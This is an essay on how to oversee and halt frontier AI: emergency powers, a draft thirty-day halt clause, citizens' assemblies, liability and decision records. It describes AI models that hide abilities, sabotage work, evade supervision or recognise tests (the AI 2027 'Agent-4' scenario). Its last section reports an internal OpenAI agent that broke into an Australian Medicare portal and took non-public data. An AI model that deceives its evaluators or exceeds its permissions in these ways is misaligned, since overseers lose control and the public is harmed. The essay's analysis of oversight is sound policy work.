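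Britain's AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with the companies and cannot stop them. Ministers could perhaps use the Civil Contingencies Act to shut down a data centre in Britain if an AI system threatened many lives, though no government has used the Act's emergency powers, even during the Covid-19 pandemic. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires companies to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. New York's legislature voted to forbid the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated the ban's removal from the final law.

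| Measure | Can an official use it to stop a model? | Did a legislature authorize it? |
|---|---|---|
| June 2026 executive order | No | No |
| White House accord | No | No |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | No | No |
| Amodei's plan | Yes, including a training run | Not yet |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | Yes, before deployment | Not yet |
| EU AI Act | Yes, on the European market | Yes |
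| UK Civil Contingencies Act | Perhaps, in an emergency | Yes |
| California and New York laws | No, but the state can fine the developer | Yes |

No American legislature has yet passed a law written to let an official halt a dangerous AI system. The Commerce Department effectively stopped two models in June, but it did so under an export law.

### A thirty-day halt

A clause that filled this gap could be short:

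1. This section covers any model that a developer trained with more than 10<sup>27</sup> arithmetic operations. The Director of the agency must approve three tests for signs that a model hides its abilities, sabotages its work or evades supervision. Developers must run all three every month.
2. If a model fails two of the tests, the developer must stop training and using it at once and tell the Director within 24 hours. The developer may run isolated copies to study the fault.
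3. Within 48 hours of that notice, the Director must confirm the halt or cancel it, and publish the reasons. The Director may cancel it only if someone ran a test wrongly.
4. A confirmed halt ends after 30 days unless Congress extends it by law. Both chambers must vote on an extension by day 25, after designated members have seen all the evidence.
5. The developer may appeal to a federal court, which must rule within 14 days. The halt continues meanwhile.
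6. If the model proves sound, the government must pay the direct costs of a developer that reported on time.
7. Nothing in this section authorizes anyone to use a model. The section expires after three years.

Agent-4 is well above the size limit. If the noise experiment and the probes for deception were two of the approved tests, OpenBrain would have to stop using the system as soon as both came back positive, before any whistleblower leaked a memo. The executives could still correctly argue that the evidence was inconclusive, but the clause would apply even without proof that Agent-4 is misaligned. The chief executive's compromise, to add safety training while continuing at almost full speed, would be illegal.

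The Oversight Committee could still meet, but six votes to continue would have no effect for 30 days. The committee could still bind the company to a longer pause with six votes. Researchers would have a month to study isolated copies, and Congress would hear from the researchers in private and vote. OpenBrain would lose about half of its two-month lead over DeepCent.

The clause is weakest if the President wants to race. Under a 2020 Supreme Court ruling, he could dismiss an agency's single director for any reason and appoint someone willing to find that the tests had gone wrong. Publishing the reasons would make a false finding embarrassing, but it might be hard to find anyone with standing to challenge it in court. He could also veto an extension. The committee's vote would then count again on day 31, and OpenBrain could lawfully restart Agent-4.

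A halt that lasted until Congress voted to end it would remove this problem, but it could continue for decades, like the emergencies under the 1976 act. A thirty-day limit is safer for a power that an official can use alone. But the halt's expiry on day 31 would not give the company a right to endanger everyone, because Congress would have authorized the halt without addressing a restart.

The clause answers the four questions better than the committee's contract does. Congress grants the authority, which applies to developers within American jurisdiction and covers one kind of decision. Courts can cancel a halt, Congress can repeal the law, and the authority expires after three years unless renewed.

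### Loopholes, borders and capture

Lawyers could stretch this clause as they stretched the 2001 authorization. They might read "evades supervision" to include a model that merely gives unexpected answers, and an administration could use that reading against a company it disliked. Having the agency approve named tests in advance reduces that danger, since officials can't add an "associated" fault later. Companies may respond by training their models to pass. The agency could keep the exact questions secret while the law states publicly what the tests must measure, but a system as capable as Agent-4 might still recognise a test. No wording of the law can prevent that, which is a reason to treat a pass as weak evidence of safety.

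The clause also has no force abroad, so DeepCent would carry on, and a woman in Lagos would have had no vote on the rule. Her complaint is weaker here than it was against the committee, because a halt puts her in more danger only if it helps DeepCent. Several countries could pass laws with the same tests, so that a failed test in one country led to a halt in all of them, but this would help in the story only if China were one of them. The closest arrangement in 2026 is a planned hotline between the United States and China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in November. It would let the two countries warn each other, which falls well short of a halt.

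Legislators may be able to write rules for systems that nobody has built, even though they often can't describe the case in advance. Congress in 1958 couldn't have foreseen the 737 MAX, but it knew that some aircraft would turn out to be unsafe and that someone would have to ground them. Lack of foresight is a much bigger problem for a law that tries to settle in advance when a company may deploy a transformative system, because that decision depends heavily on the system's details. The Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* suggests a different procedure, modelled on the Senate's confirmation of senior officials. Congress would consider the government's own major AI deployments, rather than relying entirely on legislation passed beforehand. A legislature could apply the same idea to a company's branch points, where a delay of some weeks for a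 vote is usually acceptable.

Waiting until legislators know more is also risky, because they may end up legislating in fear and haste, as they did when they wrote the 2001 authorization in three days. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, argues that unless people work out the mechanisms for slowing AI now, policymakers will adopt a flawed version later.

The people who understand the technology best also have the most to gain from shaping the rules. Görgen reports that Amodei dined alone with Trump on the Sunday before the accord and took suggestions for a bill to the Senate majority leader the next day. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that nobody can rely on the AI industry to restrain itself, and that outside monitors work in banking only because the government can punish the banks. Even sincere advice can serve the adviser's interests, and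 some people in the industry worry that the companies' standards body could become a barrier to smaller competitors, especially open-source developers (Li, 2026, *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*).

Regulatory capture can persist even under a good statute. The FAA, for example, let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. A law can help by exempting developers below a set size, funding the agency's own testers and making the halt compulsory, so that officials have less discretion to favor companies. These measures don't settle who chooses the tests and how many needless halts to accept. Legislators could take that choice away from the companies' lobbyists by asking a citizens' assembly to draft the triggers.

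## Citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls

In a citizens' assembly, a few dozen or a few hundred ordinary people, chosen by lottery and roughly representative of the public, study a question, hear experts, argue with one another and make recommendations. Lobbyists can spend years getting to know a legislator, but they have much less time to influence recently chosen assembly members. An assembly could discuss how much danger from AI is acceptable, but it is much less clear why people who didn't get a seat should accept its answer.

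### From 7,000 letters to 40 seats

Forty people met in French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025 to deliberate about AI. The AI centre at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, organised the assembly with the University of Geneva. According to the centre's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the organisers sent a questionnaire to 7,000 addresses that the Swiss statistics office had drawn at random. Only 734 people answered, and 177 of them volunteered for four days of discussion.

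The organisers then held a lottery weighted to meet targets for age, sex, education and political views, giving volunteers from under-represented groups a better chance of a seat. Graduates made up 49% of the volunteers but 37.5% of the final group, so a volunteer without a degree was about 1.6 times as likely to be selected as a graduate.

Weighting can correct only for what organisers measure. About 90% of the people who got a letter did not reply, and the organisers think the technical subject put some of them off. People furthest to the political right made up 11% of those who replied but 7% of those who volunteered, and the lottery raised their share only to 8%.

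The members spent the first day agreeing on rules for discussion, hearing a professor explain how AI works, and questioning two members of parliament. On the second day they heard more experts and grouped their concerns into eight issues. On the third day they cut the issues to five and wrote objectives for each. On the last day they drafted proposals, debated them and voted, while an editor changed the wording on a large screen. They ended with 20 proposals.

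An assembly of 40 people is too small to settle a close question. Suppose 55% of the public would reject a particular risk if they studied it. If the members voted as a random sample would, a majority of the 40 would accept the risk 21% of the time. With 1,000 members, that would happen less than 0.1% of the time.

### Deliberative polls

James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford, devised a related method called the deliberative poll. Members of an assembly write recommendations together, whereas participants in a deliberative poll privately answer the same questionnaire before and after their discussions. The Freeman Spogli Institute's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* describes a deliberative poll in which participants read about the costs and benefits of each proposal, talked in small groups, and put the groups' questions to experts. A control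 group of about 1,000 other people answered the questionnaire both times without deliberating.

The control group lets researchers separate the effect of deliberation from that of the news:

effect = (participants' change) − (control group's change).

If support for a rule rises from 50% to 62% among participants in a deliberative poll and from 50% to 54% in the control group, deliberation accounts for about 8 points. Participants don't have to reach agreement, so they feel less pressure to conform than members of an assembly might. But they can answer only the questions on the form, while an assembly can tell its organisers that they asked the wrong question.

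In October 2025, Fishkin's lab ran a national poll on AI with 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, plus control groups of 273 and 67 respectively. Participants discussed a Colorado law on algorithms that make predictions and decisions about people, for example in hiring, housing and healthcare (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*). With groups this small, their final answers would have to differ from the control group's by about 9 points nationally, or 18 in Colorado, for chance to be an unlikely explanation. The poll could not change the law, which Colorado had repealed and replaced by the following June (Rose 2026, *Toward Representative AI Governance*).

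In November 2025 the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab brought together 503 people from the United States and India to discuss AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user. Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft collaborated on the forum. According to the lab's *People Shaping AI*, participants liked agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of them in medicine and finance, though less so if the user had to approve an action before the agent completed it. They also wanted agents to ask users about cultural norms rather than guess. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* adds that participants consistently wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent.

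These findings are useful to a company designing an agent. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not among the six companies. Meta describes the forum as a way to understand what people expect, and does not promise to do what they asked.

### Nobody asked about a pause

The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that promotes public participation in decisions about technology, reaches more countries with its Global Dialogues, in which participants answer questions online and vote on one another's ideas. The ninth round had 1,103 participants in 69 countries, but the project recruited them through a website for paid survey-takers, and 67% were under 35. The project says the results are not a representative poll.

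In the ninth round, 65.8% of participants said that AI should never decide the rules everyone lives under, even if it decided more accurately than humans. One popular explanation was that "we humans are the ones affected". This is close to the all-affected principle, but it doesn't by itself rule out letting a committee of AI executives decide, since they are human and would be affected too.

In 2024, Taiwan's government held an assembly with a narrower purpose, which was to address the fake advertisements that scammers were making with AI. Audrey Tang, then the digital minister, recalls that officials sent text messages to 200,000 random numbers and chose 447 people to deliberate online in groups of ten. Participants had to convince the other nine people in their group before their idea could go further. That summer, Taiwan passed a law requiring online platforms to verify who was paying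 for advertisements.

| Exercise | People | Subject | Closest it came to pausing or deploying frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's grants, 2023 | 10 teams | Ways to consult the public | One team asked who should decide about frontier AI |
| Anthropic's exercise, 2023 | About 1,000 | Principles for a chatbot | Participants asked for "limits" on AI |
| Taiwan's assembly, 2024 | 447 | Scam advertisements | Not at all |
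| Stanford's national poll, 2025 | 254 | Colorado's AI law | Not at all |
| Industry-wide forum, 2025 | 503 | AI agents | Whether users should approve an agent's actions |
| Swiss assembly, 2025 | 40 | Members chose the issues | A call to limit AI's autonomous decisions |
| Global Dialogues, round 9 | 1,103 | AI in democratic decisions | Whether AI should ever set society's rules |

None of these exercises asked people whether a company should deploy or pause a frontier system. The Swiss case is the most surprising, because the members chose their own issues and 63% of respondents to the survey that preceded the assembly were very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable. The 20 proposals include a federal AI office, a tax on providers whose AI destroys jobs, and a label for human-made work, but none covers halting a dangerous system. Perhaps the members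 kept to what Swiss politicians could do, since the leading AI companies are elsewhere. Their briefings also focused on how AI works, Swiss projects and digital sovereignty.

The two exercises from 2023 came closest to the decision-makers, but neither was binding on the company that paid for it. OpenAI funded ten teams, out of nearly 1,000 applicants, to test ways of consulting the public. One team produced *Recursive Public* (Devine, Krasodomski-Jones and colleagues, 2023), which is about who should make decisions on frontier AI and under what oversight. The Odyssean Institute, which is developing a rival process, complains that the programme was purely advisory and resembled "market research masquerading as a public good".

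Anthropic went further and trained a model on principles that its American participants had suggested. Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale who advised OpenAI's programme, writes in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that the model was less biased than the standard one in some areas. But the principles affected only part of the model's training, and Anthropic was free to drop them. A small internal team, with help from a few outside experts, wrote the new constitution for Claude that Anthropic published in January 2026.

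### What became of France's 149 proposals

Governments can ignore recommendations too. In 2019 President Emmanuel Macron asked 150 people to work out how France could cut its greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from their 1990 level by 2030, in a spirit of social justice. They met over nine months and made 149 proposals. Macron had promised to submit these "without a filter" to parliament or a referendum, or to adopt them directly as regulations.

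He rejected three immediately, including a tax on large dividends. Ministers and parliament then weakened many others. For example, the members wanted to end domestic flights wherever a train could make the journey in under four hours, but the 2021 law set the limit at two and a half hours. A referendum on adding climate protection to the constitution never took place because the two chambers of parliament could not agree on the wording. The members gave the government an average grade of 3.3 out of 10 for how well it had followed their proposals.

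The convention's members had good reason to be angry that Macron broke his promise, but he should never have made it. Voters had elected the parliament, not the convention, and it would be strange if 150 people could oblige legislators to pass 149 measures unchanged. A government can more sensibly promise to answer every recommendation in public by a fixed date and give reasons for each refusal. The parliament of Belgium's small German-speaking region accepted a similar duty in 2019. An AI company could promise the same, but the public couldn't vote it out if it broke its word.

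### Does a lottery give anyone authority?

Fishkin says that Meta's 2023 forum on chatbots revealed "the public's considered judgments" (the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Navigating the Future of AI*). The forum directly revealed only the judgments of its 1,545 participants in four countries, but Fishkin claims that other people would have reached similar views through the same process. Such a forum is a much better way to learn what the public would accept than an executive's guess. The public's agreement is still hypothetical, however, and Dworkin objected that hypothetical agreement binds nobody.

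In *Open Democracy* (2020), Landemore argues that assemblies chosen by lottery can do more than reveal public opinion. They can represent the public and even make its laws. Elections favour the rich, the well connected and the self-confident, while a lottery gives everyone an equal chance of a seat. But if 1,000 seats were open to all 8.2 billion people, each person's chance would be about one in 8 million, which hardly anyone would count as having a say. The lottery's real advantage is that the assembly resembles the population, so most people will probably have someone in it who shares their interests and worries.

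Cristina Lafont, a philosopher at Northwestern University, argues in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) that this resemblance is not enough. Suppose an assembly accepts a 1% risk of extinction by 60 votes to 40, and a woman who wasn't selected disagrees. Supporters of the assembly tell her that people like her have studied the matter. But some people like her voted against, and she can't tell which side she would have joined. The 60 have also read and heard things she hasn't, so they are no longer like her in the relevant respect. She never chose them and can't remove them. If their decision binds her anyway, she has to defer to them blindly.

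Some evidence suggests that deliberation makes participants less typical. The Swiss members said they felt more favourable towards AI after their four days. In the poll that the Freeman Spogli Institute describes, the share of Turkish participants who had used AI rose from nearly 70% to 84%. Both groups may have learned something, which is the purpose of deliberation, but Lafont's point is that the rest of the population hasn't learned it yet.

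Defenders of assemblies often compare them to juries, whose verdicts we accept even though we didn't hear the evidence. But a jury applies a law made by elected legislators to a single case, and a convicted defendant can appeal. An assembly that decided how much risk everyone should face would be making the law itself. A better reply to Lafont's objection about blind deference is that members can publish their evidence, their reasons and the losing side's arguments, so that people outside the assembly can judge the reasons for themselves. Those who are persuaded no longer need to trust the members, though those who aren't are still being asked to defer.

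Lafont wants assemblies to inform public debate and challenge officials, but to leave the decision to people whom everyone can hold to account. Ireland did roughly this with abortion. In 2017 an assembly of 99 citizens and a judge recommended ending the constitutional ban, and 64% of the members who voted favoured allowing abortion without restriction as to reasons. A parliamentary committee examined the recommendations, politicians and campaigners argued about them for months, and in May 2018 66.4% of voters voted to repeal the ban. People who disagreed with the assembly didn't have to defer to it, because everyone on the electoral register could vote.

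People may share some of Lafont's doubts. When the Collective Intelligence Project asked how participants would most like their communities to make decisions, only 8.4% wanted another person to decide for them. Nearly half wanted to decide for themselves, with an AI helping them understand the issues.

Her objection doesn't support OpenBrain's committee, though. Everyone outside it has to defer to ten people who don't resemble the population, hold no public hearings and have companies or careers at stake. An assembly would be an improvement even if it lacked the authority to decide.

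### Who chooses the questions and the experts

A perfectly representative assembly can still give the answer its sponsor wanted, because the sponsor chose the question. DemocracyNext argues in *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance* that AI companies keep control of the agenda in their own exercises, so important questions never come up. In the industry-wide forum, for example, six companies that use or sell AI asked how people wanted agents to behave, which assumes that there will be agents.

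Interested parties can still limit an assembly's choices if they write the list its members choose from. Tech Policy Press' *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* proposes a council of 100 Americans who would serve for two years and select three constitutions for AI models, but could not draft one. AI companies would supply some of the candidate constitutions, and experts from government and industry would compile the training materials. Members would have no option to oppose building the model at all.

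Briefings are harder to judge because members can't easily tell what the speakers left out. In Switzerland, the EPFL AI Center organised the assembly, helped to pay for it and supplied the professor who gave the main briefing. The members then recommended lasting public funding for AI research and named EPFL as one possible recipient. They may have had good reasons, and they rated the centre's neutrality 9.8 on a scale that went up to 11. But if an AI company briefed an assembly that then recommended funding AI companies, it would struggle to persuade people that the process was fair.

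The industry-wide forum did this better. Academics and non-profits, including the Collective Intelligence Project, checked the briefing materials for balance, and some of them answered participants' questions. For a branch point, organisers could give both someone who wants to stop development and someone who wants to speed it up a veto over misleading passages. Organisers could also accept company money only through a fund that the companies can't withdraw.

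Even a carefully run exercise would not give a sponsoring company the right to act on the result. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) argues that fair procedures can improve how a company uses its power without justifying its having that power: "procedural polish cannot substitute for public authorship." He is writing about perceived legitimacy, but the point also applies to whether the company has the right to act.

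### A global consultation run by AI companies

Most national assemblies would exclude a farmer in Malawi. In *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*, Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) called for a worldwide deliberation on AI. Altman was then describing a deliberation among all humans as a dream scenario. The worldwide deliberation didn't happen, and in August 2026 Landemore asked Amodei, Altman and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to convene it themselves.

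She would prefer a slower process in person but doubts that there is time. ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta AI each reach about a billion people a month, which gives their owners a way to question more of humanity than any government can. Her plan has three stages:

1. AI models ask people everywhere what they want AI to do for them, "if anything", what it should never do and who should govern it. The models turn the answers into a draft global constitution within months, showing where regions disagree.
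2. People discuss the draft with one another online, with AI facilitators, and correct it.
3. Countries hold assemblies and, where possible, referendums. A global citizens' assembly, preferably one that the United Nations convenes, then ratifies, changes or replaces the draft.

The constitution would have no legal force. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments often violate but which still has influence. She thinks countries that refused to take part could lose access to joint safety research or to chips on favourable terms.

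One objection she raises herself is that chatbot users are not a fair sample of humanity. Even if nobody used more than one of the three services, they would reach about three billion people, less than 40% of the world. More than two billion people are offline, and none of the three companies offers its chatbot in mainland China. She answers that the men who wrote early democratic constitutions left out women, and that later generations kept those constitutions and corrected them. That is a reasonable defence of an imperfect statement of values, but a poor defence of a decision to deploy, because people excluded from an irreversible decision can't correct it later.

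Another objection is that the models summarising the answers may not reflect the public's values. Landemore cites an investigation by The Economist, which compared 25 leading models with a survey of people in 88 countries. The models' values were often more extreme than the average person's, and some were more secular or individualist than those of any society. She suggests using several models so that there is a record of where they disagree, but a few companies would control all of them. An AI company's product would therefore summarise what the public thinks about restraining AI companies. The public may also not want AI to have this role. In the Global Dialogues, only 13.5% of a young and digitally engaged group would base new policies or rules on common ground that an AI had identified.

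A company that convenes a deliberation can also end it, narrow the question or ignore the answer. Landemore, who knows this from experience, writes that OpenAI's programme never came close to matching the company's reach. Her plan relies on its third stage to take the process away from the companies. But that stage is the slowest and needs government funding, so if time runs out, the world would be left with the part the companies ran.

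Within weeks, Landemore was calling for a more independent body. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, which she wrote with Tang (2026), proposes a global assembly independent of both AI companies and national governments. It compares the AI race to a stag hunt, Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. Each can leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal. They would all prefer the stag, but a hunter who expects the others to leave will go after a hare. On this view, companies and governments would happily slow down together if each could trust the rest. For that, they need inspections and "a witness that is credible to all parties". Evaluators whom a company invites, and who use the company's own risk thresholds, can't fill that role for a rival government.

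Washington and Beijing might well be less suspicious of assembly members chosen by lottery than of each other's officials. But the members would have to rely on inspectors for the facts, and the inspectors would still need access. If one government would rather race even if the other held back, it isn't in a stag hunt, and reassurance won't change its mind.

Organisers tried global selection on a small scale for the 2021 Global Assembly on the climate crisis. They chose 100 points on a map by lottery, weighted by population, and local groups recruited people near each one. A proportional assembly of 100 would have about 18 members from India, 17 from China and 4 from the United States, but only about a one-in-four chance of including anyone from Malawi. A larger assembly would include small countries more reliably, but it wouldn't make it safe for members from dictatorships to disagree with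 their governments.

### Questions that can wait for an assembly

Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, argues that citizens' assemblies are good at deciding what a society values and how much risk it will bear, and at judging afterwards whether officials kept to those values. They are bad at diagnosing a technical fault, which requires speed, specialist knowledge and sometimes access to secrets that are dangerous to spread. In an emergency, officials should act, but within limits that an assembly helped to set beforehand.

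*Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* argues that standing assemblies could keep up with AI better than elected legislatures do. They could be faster than the French convention, which took nine months, long enough for METR's measure of AI capability to grow nearly sixfold. The Swiss members finished 15 days after they first met. If organisers had already chosen and briefed the members, an assembly could finish within OpenBrain's two-month lead over DeepCent. It still couldn't decide overnight whether to switch off a system that was copying itself. A standing assembly is also less protected from lobbying than a newly drawn one, because lobbyists have time to find out who its members are.

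A legislature could give an assembly of 150 people six months to consider how much risk is acceptable and recommend how many needless halts to tolerate, and whose agreement a company should need before it restarts a system that failed its tests. Legislators would then vote on the recommendations, so the authority would come from people voters can replace. If such a public standard had existed in *AI 2027*, the executives who wanted to keep Agent-4 running would have had to explain why they were ignoring it, instead of making up their own during the meeting.

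The members should be careful about answering with a single number. If they required the chance of catastrophe to be below 1 in 10,000, someone would still have to estimate the chance for each system, and a company that wanted to restart would prefer an optimistic estimator. Suppose three independent teams put the risk at 1 in 100,000, 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 50. The system would meet the limit on the middle estimate but not on the highest. The assembly could recommend using the highest, though this would sometimes delay a safe system because one team had overestimated the risk. A member whose child was waiting for a new medicine might argue for the middle one.

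## Holding deciders to account when the outcome cannot be undone

A public limit on risk achieves little if executives can ignore it without consequences. Societies usually impose consequences after the harm is done, when voters remove a minister, a court fines a company or a medical tribunal strikes off a surgeon, but an AI catastrophe may leave no voters, court or tribunal to impose them.

### Explaining, questioning and judging

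Accountability began as bookkeeping. In 1085 William the Conqueror made England's property holders declare what they owned. Authorities now answer to citizens instead, according to Mark Bovens in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007).

Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a parliament, a court or an audit office. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, and the forum can ask questions and pass judgement. The forum doesn't have to punish the actor, but it must be possible for the actor to face consequences for a bad answer. A company that posts a safety report on its website is transparent, which is useful, but it isn't accountable until a specific body can question it and act on its answers.

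In a later paper, *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens distinguishes accountability as a virtue from accountability as a mechanism. Amodei has some of the virtue, since he talks about the dangers of his own work more openly than most executives do. But he could stop at any time, and a mechanism has to work even on people who would rather not explain themselves.

In *AI 2027*, Congress could be the forum that holds OpenBrain's committee to account, since it is already issuing subpoenas. It would then face what Bovens calls the problem of many hands, where so many people contribute to a decision that outsiders can't tell who is responsible. A forum can blame the organisation, its head, every member equally, or each person according to what they did. Bovens thinks blaming everyone equally suits only special cases, such as small cabinets that decide together. A committee of ten is about that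 size, but equal blame would treat the four members who voted to shelve Agent-4 the same as the six who kept it running. Judging each member separately would be fairer, but it requires a record of who voted for what and why.

In the race ending, accountability fails completely because nobody survives to question the deciders. A smaller disaster would leave a forum in place, but its sanctions could still be late or inadequate. Voters would have to wait for the November 2028 election. A court could act sooner, but the company may not have enough money to pay for the harm.

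### A company that cannot pay

The economist Steven Shavell pointed out in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that someone who can't pay for all the harm they might cause has too little reason to prevent it, because the law can't take more than they have.

Suppose a company worth $1 trillion, roughly what investors thought Anthropic was worth in May, runs a system that could do $100 trillion of damage, a little less than the world economy produces in a year. If the system does that much damage, a court can take the whole company and still cover only 1% of the loss.

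This affects what the company will spend on safety. A precaution that lowers the chance of the disaster by one percentage point saves the world $1 trillion on average, but it saves the company only 1% of its own value, or $10 billion. A company that looks only at its own losses will reject the precaution if it costs $11 billion. The gap widens as the harm grows. If we valued each life at just $1 million, human extinction would cost $8,200 trillion, and the company would bear about 1/8,200 of that cost.

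An executive who would die along with everyone else has a real incentive to be careful, but that incentive accounts for only his own life out of 8.2 billion. An ageing executive also has less to lose from a gamble on longer life than most of the people he endangers.

Shavell later examined compulsory insurance as a remedy. An insurer that must pay for a disaster has reason to inspect the companies it covers and charge careless ones more, so a careless company pays some of the cost before anything goes wrong. This works only if the insurer can tell careful companies from careless ones. Otherwise they all pay the same premium, and insurance gives them less reason to take care.

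Insurers also run out of money. American nuclear operators must buy insurance and contribute to the cost of one another's accidents, and together these provide about $16 billion. The Fukushima accident in Japan has cost well over $100 billion. A fair premium for a 1% yearly chance of a $100 trillion disaster would be $1 trillion a year, and no insurer could pay the claim. A law requiring full cover would therefore amount to a ban. A ban might be the right policy, but legislators who want one should vote for it openly.

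Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, has a cleverer reply in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He would make companies pay for uninsurable disasters through punitive damages in smaller cases, while the company and the court both still exist. Suppose a way of running AI agents has a 10% chance of causing an accident that does $100 million of damage, and a 1-in-100,000 chance of causing the $100 trillion disaster. The company could never pay $99 trillion of that. To make up for it, a court that hears the case about the accident should add

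(chance of the disaster × harm the company couldn't pay for) / chance of the accident,

which comes to $9.9 billion.

That is 99 times the actual damage, and in 2003 the US Supreme Court indicated that punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the compensation. American courts also usually reserve them for malice or recklessness, a requirement that Weil would drop. Someone would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened, with billions of dollars depending on the estimate. The method also works only after an accident, and a system like Agent-4, which hides its aims, might behave well until it was too late to sue anyone.

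Even perfect liability law would only put a price on endangering people, so a company willing to pay could still do it without their consent.

### Answering before the act

If a decision can't be reversed, the people making it have to explain it and be judged on it beforehand. Bovens treats accountability as happening after a decision, but he mentions that parliamentary committees can make ministers justify their positions before a meeting in Brussels, and may force them to change an unconvincing one. Denmark's committee on European affairs is especially active. Bovens also counts a veto among the consequences that a body holding someone to account can impose.

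Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, propose something similar for AI companies. They argue that people control an irreversible decision only if someone can prevent it. Their October paper proposes three measures: a named person on every important decision, an outside supervisor who can stop it, and published figures for how long a system takes to build and to check. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they may gain if companies adopt the idea.

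Under the plan, before a company acts, it records who supplied the evidence, who objected and what they said, who decided, and whether anyone can still stop or undo the decision. The public gets a summary that names the decider. Only the supervisor learns who objected, so a junior engineer can object without risking her career. If things go badly, reviewers judge how the person decided, not how the decision turned out. Judging by results would encourage people to avoid risks they should take, like a surgeon who keeps his death rate down by refusing to operate on the sickest patients.

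For OpenBrain, such a record would list the six members who kept Agent-4 running and show whether they had answered the safety researchers in writing. Rosenbacke and colleagues expect some companies to cheat by logging an objection after the decision, when it is too late to change anything. They also warn that naming the deciders is only for show if a bad record has no consequences.

The supervisor is a team that works inside the company, with the same access as an employee. All the participating companies pay into a common fund for these teams, so no company pays its own team directly. A concern goes first to a senior manager, then to the board, then to an independent body, with a time limit at each step. The supervisor can stop any action on a short, published list: starting a very large training run, releasing a very capable model, or letting AI agents work outside a sealed test environment.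 Anthropic has promised outside evaluators this level of access, but Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that the promise doesn't include independent funding or the power to stop anything.

A company could weaken a supervisor by writing the list so that it never applies, or by choosing who gets the job. The paper's test for this is "who can fire the supervisor, and who pays the pension". A supervisor may also fail to use its powers. Switzerland's financial regulator worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest one. The bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

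The most original part of the proposal is its two clocks. For each new generation of AI system, the company would publish the time from the start of training until the system is ready for release, and the time an independent team needs to finish a review whose contents were fixed beforehand. Neither number has a safe level, and a long review can still be a bad one. The paper puts more weight on what it calls review debt, which builds up when a company starts on the next system before anyone has resolved the open questions about the last one. Each company would therefore publish a rule for what it must finish before taking the next step. Companies could cheat here as well, by starting the first clock late or by having people who don't understand the system sign off the review.

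A company could publish its records, clocks and rule next week without anyone's agreement. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare this to limited liability, which British companies received in return for publishing their accounts. The power to stop a company needs a contract, which they would bring into force only after enough companies had signed, so that the first to sign didn't fall behind the others. They think legislation has to follow, because a company facing an expensive stop could leave the contract or move the work abroad.

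As a source of authority, the contract has the same weakness as OpenBrain's, because the companies grant the supervisor its power and the people at risk don't sign. The independent body would have five to seven members, and only they could remove one another, so the public would have no more control over them than over Anthropic's trustees. The paper is also inconsistent, saying in one place that only this body can extend an emergency stop and in another that it has no power to stop anything. Still, a supervisor would need humanity's permission to approve a launch, but not to halt a company that has agreed to be halted. The plan should say clearly that a supervisor's silence doesn't count as approval.

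### The Medicare breach

On 18 June 2026 someone at OpenAI had an internal AI agent, without the usual safeguards of a public model, researching medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get unpublished data from an Australian health institute, then broke into a statistics portal run by Medicare, the country's public health insurer, and took public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

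OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after searching billions of past agent runs. On 10 September the company emailed an address where the public reports security problems. Staff checked that inbox once a day and read the message about 36 hours later. The news reached the prime minister's office nine days after the email.

| Interval | Length | Who could have shortened it |
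|---|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record of it | Up to 55 days | OpenAI |
| From that record to the email | At least 29 days | OpenAI |
| From the email to the prime minister's office | 9 days | The Australian government |

According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating so it could give a detailed account, but that it should have shared its early findings sooner. The company found no sign that the agent had seen patients' records. Even so, the 84 days before the email are longer than OpenBrain's lead over DeepCent.

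*Who Can Say No?* proposes a register of agents, which would have required this agent to have a named owner, a one-line purpose, an expiry date and only the permissions that purpose needed. Research on medical spending doesn't require running commands on a government's server. A register entry can't physically stop an agent, but it would have identified the person who had to explain why this one lacked the usual safeguards. A decision record would also have named whoever chose to wait in August.

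A supervisor could have refused to let the agent onto the open internet, but probably wouldn't have done so for such a dull task without a warning. There was a warning in May. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic from other agents that month but didn't grasp its significance until an audit in July. A supervisor who saw that traffic and insisted on an explanation might have prevented the June breach.

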